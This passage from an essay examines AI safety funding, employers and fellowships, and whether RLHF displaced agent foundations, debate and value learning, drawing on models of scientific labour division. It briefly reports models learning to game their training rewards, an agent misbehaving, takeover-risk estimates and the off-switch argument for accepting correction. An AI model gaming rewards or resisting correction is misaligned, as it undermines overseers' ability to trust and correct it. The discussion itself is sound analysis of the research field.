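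Grant-makers also opened new rounds for interpretability in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised awards of $300,000 to $1 million from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. One $1 million award would roughly equal all the interpretability funding in the dataset. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that detect and correct deceptive behaviour, and requires them to outperform simpler baselines. That is close to the test Google DeepMind's team applied to sparse autoencoders, so the pragmatic turn in interpretability has reached at least one funder. The call is a pilot, and the foundation may invest much more if it goes well.

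Other rounds had wider aims. According to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, Schmidt's Science of Trustworthy AI programme offered up to $5 million per project, and Schmidt joined Google DeepMind and others in offering up to $1 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. Some of these topics have little to do with preference training or its traditional rivals.

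### Donations that depend on AI companies

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of employees take part in a donation-matching programme, in which the company gave three dollars for every dollar that many early staff donated. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

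Only some of this money will go to AI safety. According to Olson, Anthropic expects its safety and interpretability research to continue inside the company and wants the new fund to make other kinds of giving possible, such as help with AI's effects on jobs. Employees may choose differently. Many who care about safety could favour the programmes they know from work, or they might fund research their employer neglects. Their pledges alone don't show which they will do.

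Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) stresses that this is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If 2.5% of that money went to AI safety, it would be $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

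More donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but they might all lose money at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot of money in AI. If so, a fall in AI shares could hit most of the funders together, and the field is less protected than a count of 2.7 equal-sized funders implies. Another commenter thought this might be less serious than it sounds, because a crash would probably mean slower AI progress and less need for urgent research.

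The field has lost a major donor before. The FTX Future Fund, which a cryptocurrency exchange financed, announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022. The dataset records only $18.7 million of AI safety grants from it before the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients then had to return money. Losing another major donor would probably hurt new and small groups most, because they seldom have several donors. Resolution, for example, has only one funder so far.

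### Who employs safety researchers

Headcounts by method are even rougher than the grant figures. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 full-time staff work on unlearning, which may be several times the number working on Scientist AI.

Companies also employ people in rival programmes. Anthropic has separate teams for interpretability, control and scalable oversight, among others. Google DeepMind has teams for interpretability and amplified oversight, its name for scalable oversight. Neither company lists a team for agent foundations, although DeepMind's Causal Incentives group studies some related questions. A newcomer who wants to work at a large company can therefore choose from several methods, but nearly all involve existing models. The lists don't give team sizes, so a company with many safety teams could still have most of its staff working on preference training.

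The three-conference dataset shows how often company researchers work on papers that other organisations lead:

| Organisation | Safety papers it led | Safety papers with any of its authors |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and Mila is a research institute in Montreal. The order of the first three depends on how the compilers assigned papers. They could credit MATS with leading a paper that only thanked it in the acknowledgements, but they credited DeepMind only when its own staff led the paper. They also credited Mila with some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. The gap between DeepMind's two figures is more informative than the order, because it shows that DeepMind researchers helped to write at least 65 safety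 papers that another organisation led. This gives them many chances to influence what people outside the company study.

The number of employers has also grown. The grant dataset's compiler found 24 AI safety organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 in 2025. Many have one to five people. The high count for 2024 may partly reflect a more thorough search of recent years. More employers may not mean a wider choice of methods, since at least six of the new organisations work on interpretability, including Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex. Others are further from the default, such as LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, aims to specify safety properties in advance and build systems that provably have them.

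### How newcomers choose a topic

Many people enter the field through a fellowship. Coefficient Giving funds several, including MATS, the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA. It says that MATS trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year and that graduates of these programmes have contributed to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. Since this is a funder's account of its own successes, it is better evidence of which topics the funder values than of which topics most fellows choose.

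A fellowship can make up for a shortage of mentors on a rival method by choosing whom it recruits, but it can't make up for a shortage of jobs. Suppose 500 researchers use the default method and 10 work on a rival, and one in ten of each group mentors a newcomer. Then 50 newcomers start on the default and one starts on the rival. If a fellowship instead recruits ten mentors from the default and five from the rival, five of its 15 newcomers start on the rival. But if there is only one job working on the rival method, four of those five will have to change topics or leave the field.

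Grants can also be tied to particular mentors. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for the nonprofit FAR AI to pay for several alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. Some grant-makers are mentors themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows help Coefficient's staff process proposals and draft future calls for research. One of the stream's mentors, Jake Mendel, also helped recommend the new grant to Redwood. The same organisation can pay for a newcomer's training, supply the mentor and later decide whether to fund the newcomer's project. Coefficient could therefore have a lot of influence over research topics, but nobody has measured how much its choices change what fellows go on to study. Comparing similar applicants who ended up with different mentors would help separate the mentor's influence from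 the applicant's existing interests.

Funders also steer researchers through the wording of their calls. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed the areas the funder hoped to support and initially asked for only a 300-word expression of interest. It said that many researchers had already switched into safety and done useful work. A short first application makes switching easier, but people who need a grant still have good reason to pick a topic from the list.

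Offers of computing favour some methods more directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credit for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people doing safety research on models whose weights are public. Someone studying a new kind of preference training could use the whole amount, while someone working on decision theory might have no use for it. OpenAI says that companies are in a unique position to do research that needs leading models and a lot of computing. It is describing its own strengths, but the claim is plausible and gives a newcomer interested in such research a reason to apply to a company.

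Pay also draws researchers to the leading AI companies. Resolution offers well above the usual nonprofit and academic salaries but says it can't match those companies' equity. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to raise salaries and, through *Project Tailwind*, is looking for people to start ambitious new safety projects. It thinks many company employees could do more good by founding their own. The Anthropic listing might help, because staff who have become rich can afford to leave, though others would have a reason to stay until they have earned all their shares.

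When grants were scarce, a rival programme could lose good researchers because nobody would pay them. Coefficient Giving now says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, companies that hire for the default method can crowd out a rival even when the rival has plenty of money. Resolution will get its remaining $52 million only if it hires enough people and needs the computing power.

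## Did the rivals lose resources because of the default or on their merits?

A research programme may be short of people because it lost them to the default method or because its own researchers stopped believing in the programme. Judging by their histories, the causes seem to differ between agent foundations, scalable oversight and value learning.

### Agent foundations

The best-known organisation working on agent foundations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that made it a main focus in 2013. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. He recalled that MIRI had concentrated on more engineering-heavy projects from 2017, and that in 2020 his colleague Nate Soares had written that this push had "largely failed". Soares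 was referring to the engineering projects, not agent foundations.

A lack of money did not cause MIRI to give up alignment research. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it began scaling this research back in late 2020 and 2021, the same years it received major donations. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, and it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for about two years.

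Bourgon's explanation is that the whole field, including MIRI, had made too little progress and had little time left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. One colleague disagreed in a note to the post, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should redirect it towards safety standards and regulation.

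This account mostly supports the view that agent foundations declined on its merits, at least as MIRI, its leading organisation, judged them. But Bourgon also complained that other researchers were mostly working on topics unrelated to the main difficulties. If the default drew some of those researchers away from agent foundations, the programme might have progressed faster without the default, and MIRI might have been less pessimistic.

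Opinions differed on how good the work was. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory will help. Its author was also uneasy about relying on weaker AIs to align stronger ones, so was not simply a supporter of mainstream methods dismissing a rival. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher once supported by MIRI credited it with important progress but blamed it for poor organisation, an echo chamber and too little attention to earlier research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee's personal view was that the agent foundations team had been a clear success and that its ideas now underlie much discussion of agency. Even if its ideas were good, the programme could still have been too slow for its funders.

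MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet found a grant. His case shows that an experienced researcher who wanted to continue could have difficulty finding funding, and how much the programme depended on one employer. MIRI had done more than anyone to promote agent foundations, so its retreat may have persuaded newcomers and funders that the whole approach was hopeless.

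Smaller groups and independent researchers continue to do theoretical work. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, and theorists meet at the ILIAD conference. The large grants to theoretical work described under "Where have the money and the researchers gone?" came two years after MIRI closed its team.

### Debate and other scalable oversight

Debate was slow to develop partly because researchers had little to test it on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls building a language-model prototype for learning from human feedback in mid-2017 that did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to get a first version of iterated amplification working with language models by the end of 2018, and later judged his schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 planning to start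 with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. According to *What just happened?*, Irving said his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions until they decided to make the models stronger.

Experiments with people were discouraging too. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent could not find the mistake in it, despite knowing there was one. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a single argument for each possible answer did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

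The results improved once models could argue well. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. This supports the explanation that debate needed better tools to work. But the task was fairly easy, because the debaters could quote the story and the judge could trust that the quotations were real. There is no such text to settle a debate about whether a new drug is safe or whether an AI system has a hidden aim.

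OpenAI made the largest early commitment to scalable oversight. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and needed ways to check that system's work. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

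Of the three histories, this one contains the most direct evidence of crowding out. OpenAI promised computing power to a rival programme, and Leike, one of the team's leaders, says it was hard to get. However, his complaint was about products in general. Preference training had helped make those products successful, which made computing power more valuable for other uses, but that computing power may not have gone to research on preference training. OpenAI's board had also dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, and Sutskever was among those who had voted to dismiss him. The team might therefore have closed even if OpenAI had trained its models in some other way.

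Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue working on scalable oversight. Irving had become research director, and later chief scientist, at Britain's AI Security Institute, where he continued to work on debate before founding Resolution. Their careers suggest that people moved to employers that would support scalable oversight, rather than abandoning it because they thought it had failed.

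*What just happened?* offers a less favourable reading. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified work on RLHF as a step towards the next advance in scalable oversight, which, roughly speaking, the essay says never came. Anthropic instead handed more of the checking to AI systems, first with AI feedback and then with AI-written tests, without a principled way for people to verify the results. If this is right, the default replaced scalable oversight with a cheaper version of it. The essay also predicts that companies will soon need scalable oversight to grade tasks that have no answer key. The field would then grow a great deal, but companies would pay for methods good enough to train their next models and not good enough to supervise much more capable ones, so the work that matters most for safety could still be neglected.

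### Value learning

Researchers in value learning tried to get machines to infer what people want from their words and actions, so that nobody has to write it down. Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016 that became closely associated with this work. Preference training absorbed the basic idea, since a reward model learns what people want from their choices.

The standard method did not absorb everything. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley studied a robot that is uncertain what its owner wants and knows that it is uncertain. Suppose the robot is about to book a holiday and thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would value the trip at 10 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −10.

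| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books the trip at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Lets the owner approve or cancel | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by letting the owner cancel. If it had a single estimate of 2 and treated that as certain, it would see no benefit in waiting. A standard reward model gives this kind of single estimate, so ordinary preference training leaves out the robot's reason for accepting correction. That reason also weakens as the robot becomes more confident, and it depends on the owner knowing what is good for them, so developers may have lost less than the example suggests.

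The more ambitious goal of inferring a person's true values from behaviour ran into a problem unrelated to RLHF. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. To tell which, a researcher has to add assumptions about how people make mistakes.

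Christiano writes that much of the older alignment work addresses parts of the problem that RLHF also solves, and is needed only if RLHF takes too many human judgments to be practical. He gives no examples, but the simpler forms of value learning fit the description. RLHF turned out to be practical, so researchers working on those forms had good reason to use it. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who had both worked on value learning at Berkeley, went on to lead safety teams at Google DeepMind.

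Absorption and a real theoretical obstacle therefore explain most of value learning's apparent decline. Crowding out is more plausible for the work on uncertainty, because companies adopted the part of value learning that improved their products, and the rest no longer had a separate programme to attract students.

### Does the field reward easy problems?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field's problem is much broader than any one default. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on extracting information that a model has but does not output, realises after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and gets another grant.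 The field can fill up with people like Bob in this way without either of them being foolish or dishonest.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of those working on the hard problem and 80% of those working on the easy one get results good enough to continue. After two years, 32 people are still working on the easy problem and probably nobody is working on the hard one. This would happen even if the hard problem were a hundred times as important, because importance doesn't affect who stays.

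Wentworth adds that people instinctively avoid a problem when they can't see how to start, and find a justification afterwards. He also thinks company leaders favour safety researchers whose views allow the company to keep racing. He would recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

MIRI's history fits this argument well. Like Alice, it worked on a hard problem, concluded that it was not getting far enough and turned to policy. But if Wentworth is right, the default was not the cause. Without RLHF, most RLHF researchers would have found another problem that gave quick results, and agent foundations would have been no better off. Wentworth also counts debate among the easy topics, whereas *What just happened?* argues that RLHF displaced scalable oversight, which includes debate, so their explanations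 of why debate remained small for so long conflict.

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because a 50% chance of solving a modest problem can be worth more than a 1% chance of solving one that matters ten times as much. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that most work in any field is poor. Another reviewer found the streetlight argument insightful but thought that researchers can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Wentworth's argument explains how a field could come to work on the wrong things. He took it as given that most of the alignment field is doing so, and referred doubters to other essays.

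AE Studio, a software consultancy with experience in brain–computer interfaces, draws a different conclusion from similar worries. It argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible methods, and that the popular ones may be better than anything similar but much worse than something nobody has tried. It therefore wants to pursue many neglected ideas at once. Its first list had ten, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain signals as training feedback, and developing provably safe designs. AE Studio treats the high alignment tax of provably safe designs as a reason to spend more on them, because research might lower that tax.

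This is a good argument for looking beyond the popular methods, but it does not show that any particular neglected idea is promising, since everyone who considered the idea may have thought it looked bad. People who set out to explore widely also tend to start with what they know. Several of AE Studio's ten ideas drew on the company's own experience with brains and software, and it described them as first guesses.

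### Was RLHF a necessary first step?

Christiano argues that RLHF helped its successors. Before 2017, he writes, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with costly human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later. Debate and recursive reward modelling use the same basic parts as RLHF, particularly the reward model, so nobody could build them until those parts worked. It is also hard to persuade people to study a subtle failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure.

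He thinks some safety researchers wanted to avoid any work that made AI more useful, which would have left them with little engineering experience by the time they had something to build. But he does not count every improvement to RLHF as safety research, and he thinks researchers should have to explain which important failure their work addresses.

Christiano's critics mainly reply that RLHF made AI profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment and that RLHF was responsible for most of it. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He attributed its success largely to its free, convenient chat window and to the public not having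 noticed how good language models had become.

Habryka answered by citing the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and behaved so erratically that he considered it unfit to sell. This is useful evidence, but it relies on outsiders' guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. *What just happened?* also cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3. But OpenAI had used neither RLHF nor example answers to train that GPT-3, so the comparison can't show how much RLHF adds to training on example answers.

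Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that this was plausible, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the harm was greater because more of this money would go directly to general intelligence, and because ChatGPT might have started a race between companies.

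This dispute matters for the rivals because anything that brings powerful AI closer hurts slow programmes most. Christiano's estimate of the effect, four weeks, is less than 1% of the nine years that MIRI's median researcher expected to have. But MIRI cited the success of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as one reason for changing course, so these systems may have harmed agent foundations more by changing people's expectations than by bringing powerful AI closer.

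Christiano's account leaves open what would have happened if he, Irving and Leike had spent less time on RLHF. A commenter argued that the safety researchers' contribution made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, does matter. But if companies would have developed RLHF a year or two later, the three could have spent that time on theory or on experiments with human debaters. If RLHF diverted any resource from scalable oversight, it was most likely a few years of work by the field's founders.

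By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. In a lecture in Toronto, he warned of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) paraphrases his and Geoffrey Hinton's concern that training rewards models for getting a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

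This is not an admission that RLHF was a mistake, because Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of it would run into difficulties and might prove unworkable. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the answer themselves. RLHF was meant to prepare the way for stronger methods, and nine years after the first paper its best-known inventor does not think any of them is ready, which gives his critics some support.

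### Does the present kind of AI favour methods that fit it?

Companies and researchers may have chosen methods that fit current models because they expect those to be the models they will need to make safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that developers will keep building leading systems in broadly the present way, by training large neural networks with more computing power and data. They also think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safety methods that developers can add to existing training at short notice.

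This is a strong argument against relying on a design such as Scientist AI, which helps only if somebody builds it in time. It is a much weaker explanation of why debate remained small, because debate uses the same language models and DeepMind's own plan includes debate. It doesn't rule out agent foundations either, since that work might also help align ordinary neural networks.

Even if neural networks stay in use, today's safety training may not keep working on them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he first wrote for his colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger says that current language models are mostly well aligned but that he is still very worried about future ones. Assuming that neural networks will stay in use may also help keep them in use, because if safety researchers only develop methods for the present kind of AI, a company that considers a safer design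 will find less research to support it.

Short timelines strengthen the case for methods that are nearly ready. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the critical period for AI will come within three years and, if it doesn't, the same chance in every three years after that. The chance that a project will finish in time is then

0.5^(years needed / 3)

A two-year project has a 63% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has about a 10% chance. The longer project would have to be more than six times as valuable to be the better choice. Someone who expects the critical period to be much further off would see little difference between the two projects' chances. A fall in support for slow programmes after 2022 could therefore be a reasonable response to rapid progress in AI, even if the default method had no influence.

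However, people who agree about timelines have reached very different conclusions about what to do. MIRI turned to policy because it wanted governments to secure more time. In his November interview, Christiano asked companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. If AI can speed up mathematics that much, a theoretical programme that would once have taken ten years might take two, and the argument against agent foundations becomes much weaker. Such a programme would still need people who can ask the right questions and recognise a useful answer.

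### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The most direct test is whether funders and reviewers treat equally good proposals differently. A funder that collected scores from specialists in each programme, as suggested earlier, could check whether proposals on the default method won more grants than equally rated proposals on a rival. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison. Demski's difficulty in finding a grant could be due to unfair treatment, slow paperwork or reasonable doubt about his project.

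There is more evidence about why people changed direction, although it comes from only a few well-known cases:

| Who changed | What they did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2017 | Put theory aside to build RLHF | Later methods would need the same parts |
| MIRI, from late 2020 | Cut back research and turned to policy | Too little progress and too little time |
| Christiano, 2021 | Left OpenAI | To return to theory |
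| Leike, 2024 | Took scalable oversight to another company | OpenAI's priorities and a shortage of computing power |

Only Leike describes a shortage of resources. The rest say they chose the work they thought would help most, though people seldom say they changed topics for money or status. The list also leaves out anyone who considered a rival method as a student but never started working on it. Researchers could survey fellowship applicants about what they wanted to work on before they applied, what they ended up doing, and why.

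A third kind of evidence is whether rivals recover when the default method loses support, as they should if it was holding them back. This happened within mechanistic interpretability, where research on neurons gained attention after sparse autoencoders disappointed people. It has not clearly happened with preference training. When Claude misbehaved as an agent, Anthropic added to the model's training rather than turning to a rival method, perhaps because the additions worked, or because it already had the staff and equipment for more training.

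Debate has recovered without any such failure, since Resolution received its $160 million while preference training was still standard. If experienced people leave AI companies for Resolution's well-paid jobs, a lack of such jobs was probably keeping them away from debate. If Resolution struggles to fill its posts, the reason could be doubts about debate or the value of people's shares in AI companies, and asking those who turned it down would help show which.

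## How much variety of method is worth paying for?

A rival method can deserve support even when everyone agrees that the default is more promising. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance of finding it with X-ray photographs than by building models by guesswork, so they all use X-rays. If guesswork is the only method that would work, they never find the structure. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but someone directing the whole group would assign a few of them to model building.

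Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which physical calculations seemed to rule out in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks their belief in it may have been unreasonable but still benefited geology.

### The best split between two methods

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, n, towards a ceiling, p:

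chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−n/s))

The number s sets how many people a method needs. With s = 20, the first 20 people bring the method to 63% of its ceiling, and each additional person adds less than the one before.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. The default method has a ceiling of 60%, its rival has a ceiling of 30%, and s is 20 for both. The two methods succeed or fail independently.

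| Researchers on the default | Researchers on the rival | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 90 | 10 | 64.1% |
| 80 | 20 | 66.7% |
| 63 | 37 | 68.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.4% |
| 0 | 100 | 29.8% |

The best split puts 37 people on a method half as promising as the default. Moving the first ten people from the default to the rival lowers the default's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points and raises the rival's from zero to 12%. The first 20 provide more than four fifths of the possible gain. A funder who doesn't know the best split can therefore get most of the benefit by supporting a rival at well below the ideal level.

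The gain depends on how the two methods' chances of success are related. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that they could never both succeed. On that assumption, the best split here is 57 to 43, and the chance of success rises to 83%. If the rival could work only when the default also worked, supporting it would add almost nothing.

### Can the pursuit of credit spread researchers out?

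Nobody directs a whole field, so Kitcher asked what researchers would do if they cared only about winning a prize. He assumed that when a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of getting the credit. If all 100 researchers in the example use the default, each has about a 0.6% chance. One person who moved to the rival would have a 1.5% chance, so researchers switch until nobody can gain by switching, which leaves 72 on the default and 28 on the rival. The field's chance of success is then 67.8%, only slightly below the best possible. As a group, these selfish researchers do much better than high-minded ones who all choose the most promising method.

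The earlier example based on Acemoglu's work had a less encouraging result because latecomers shared the credit for the rival's success. In Kitcher's model, only researchers who were already using a method when it succeeded share the credit. So the prospect of credit encourages researchers to work on different methods if people in the field remember who worked on each one before it became popular.

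Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argues that this custom helps society by allocating people efficiently among research programmes, and that it does this best where a second success adds little. Once chemists know a molecule's structure, for example, they gain little from finding it again.

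AI safety often does not meet that condition, because a second working method can protect people when the first one fails. If the field in the example needed both methods to work, it would do best to split its researchers evenly between them, which would give a 15% chance that both work. Rewarding only the first success would then draw too few researchers to the rival method.

Real rewards are also less extreme than the rule implies. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes Hill and Stein's study of more than 1,600 races to publish the structure of a protein or similar molecule. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to appear in a journal. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) also argues, against both Kitcher and Strevens, that rewarding the first discovery discourages people from repeating experiments. That matters for safety, where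 someone needs to check that a method works as its inventors believe.

Kitcher found that credit can fail to spread people out when a method needs a critical mass. In his other formula, progress starts slowly, speeds up and then stops at M people:

chance of success = p × (3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³)

Suppose M is 30 and the ceilings are still 60% and 30%. The field has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, which would give it a 72% chance of success. But if everyone starts on the default, a person who leaves alone has only a 0.1% chance of credit, compared with 0.6% for staying, so nobody leaves and the field stays at 60%. If eight people move together, each has a chance of nearly 0.7%, and others then have a reason to follow. Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who take their students with them can make a field more flexible.

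### What happens when a group agrees too soon

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each method's prospects, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied people who have to learn them from experience. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with a group of doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new drug works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, looks at some colleagues' results, and updates their beliefs.

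With such a small difference between the drugs, about 46% of the trials of the new drug make it look worse than the old one. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to stop prescribing the new drug, so they never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, a few are likely to keep using the new drug long enough to gather the evidence that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

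Early agreement on the superposition hypothesis may have held back research on single neurons in much the same way.

Zollman wanted disagreement to last for a while and then end. Passages quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* show that he saw two ways to prolong it: limiting what people hear and starting them with extreme beliefs. Doing both made disagreement last too long and was worse than doing either alone.

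Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other settings, and the advantage of having fewer connections often disappeared. With six doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the ring was right only about two percentage points more often than the fully connected group. At 53% there was no difference, because only about 3% of trials are misleading at that success rate. Larger groups also had less to gain from fewer connections. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.1% of the time in an average of 20 rounds. The ring was always right but needed 1,977 rounds.

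The benefit of restricting communication is also largest where a mistake matters least. In the original model, a doctor who chooses the wrong drug loses one success in every thousand patients. Rosenstock and colleagues think a group should collect more data, or have some members test the option that looks worse, before it considers restricting communication. They cite a related model in which people sometimes try the other option regardless of what they believe. When people did this often enough, full communication gave the best results.

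The more general idea, that a period of disagreement helps a group find the right answer, was true in all these models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that habit, garbled messages and sparse networks can improve a group's decisions in this way. In the simulations for *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps people from agreeing too soon can also delay agreement on a correct theory.

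### Searching among many approaches

Researchers usually have more than two options. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, and its height is the importance of what the approach would reveal. Simulated scientists started in flat, barren areas and looked for two hills. "Controls" ignored one another, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than groups of controls, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of mavericks and followers would be ideal in many fields.

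Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found mistakes in two of the three search rules. The controls, for example, stood still 98% of the time in barren areas, when their published rule implied that they should keep walking. Alexander and his colleagues then tested two simpler rules, again with ten scientists in each group:

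| Search rule | Groups that found both peaks | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original controls | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walk in a straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wander at random, then climb any hill | 98.9% | 249 |

The random wanderers had an advantage over the controls because they could see which way was uphill, while the controls had to find out by trial and error. But the comparison shows that identical scientists who ignore one another can search this landscape quickly. Alexander and colleagues accept that dividing up research has benefits, such as letting people specialise, but deny that this model provides another reason for it. They found that learning from others helped on more rugged landscapes only in some conditions, and researchers may have no way of knowing whether those conditions hold.

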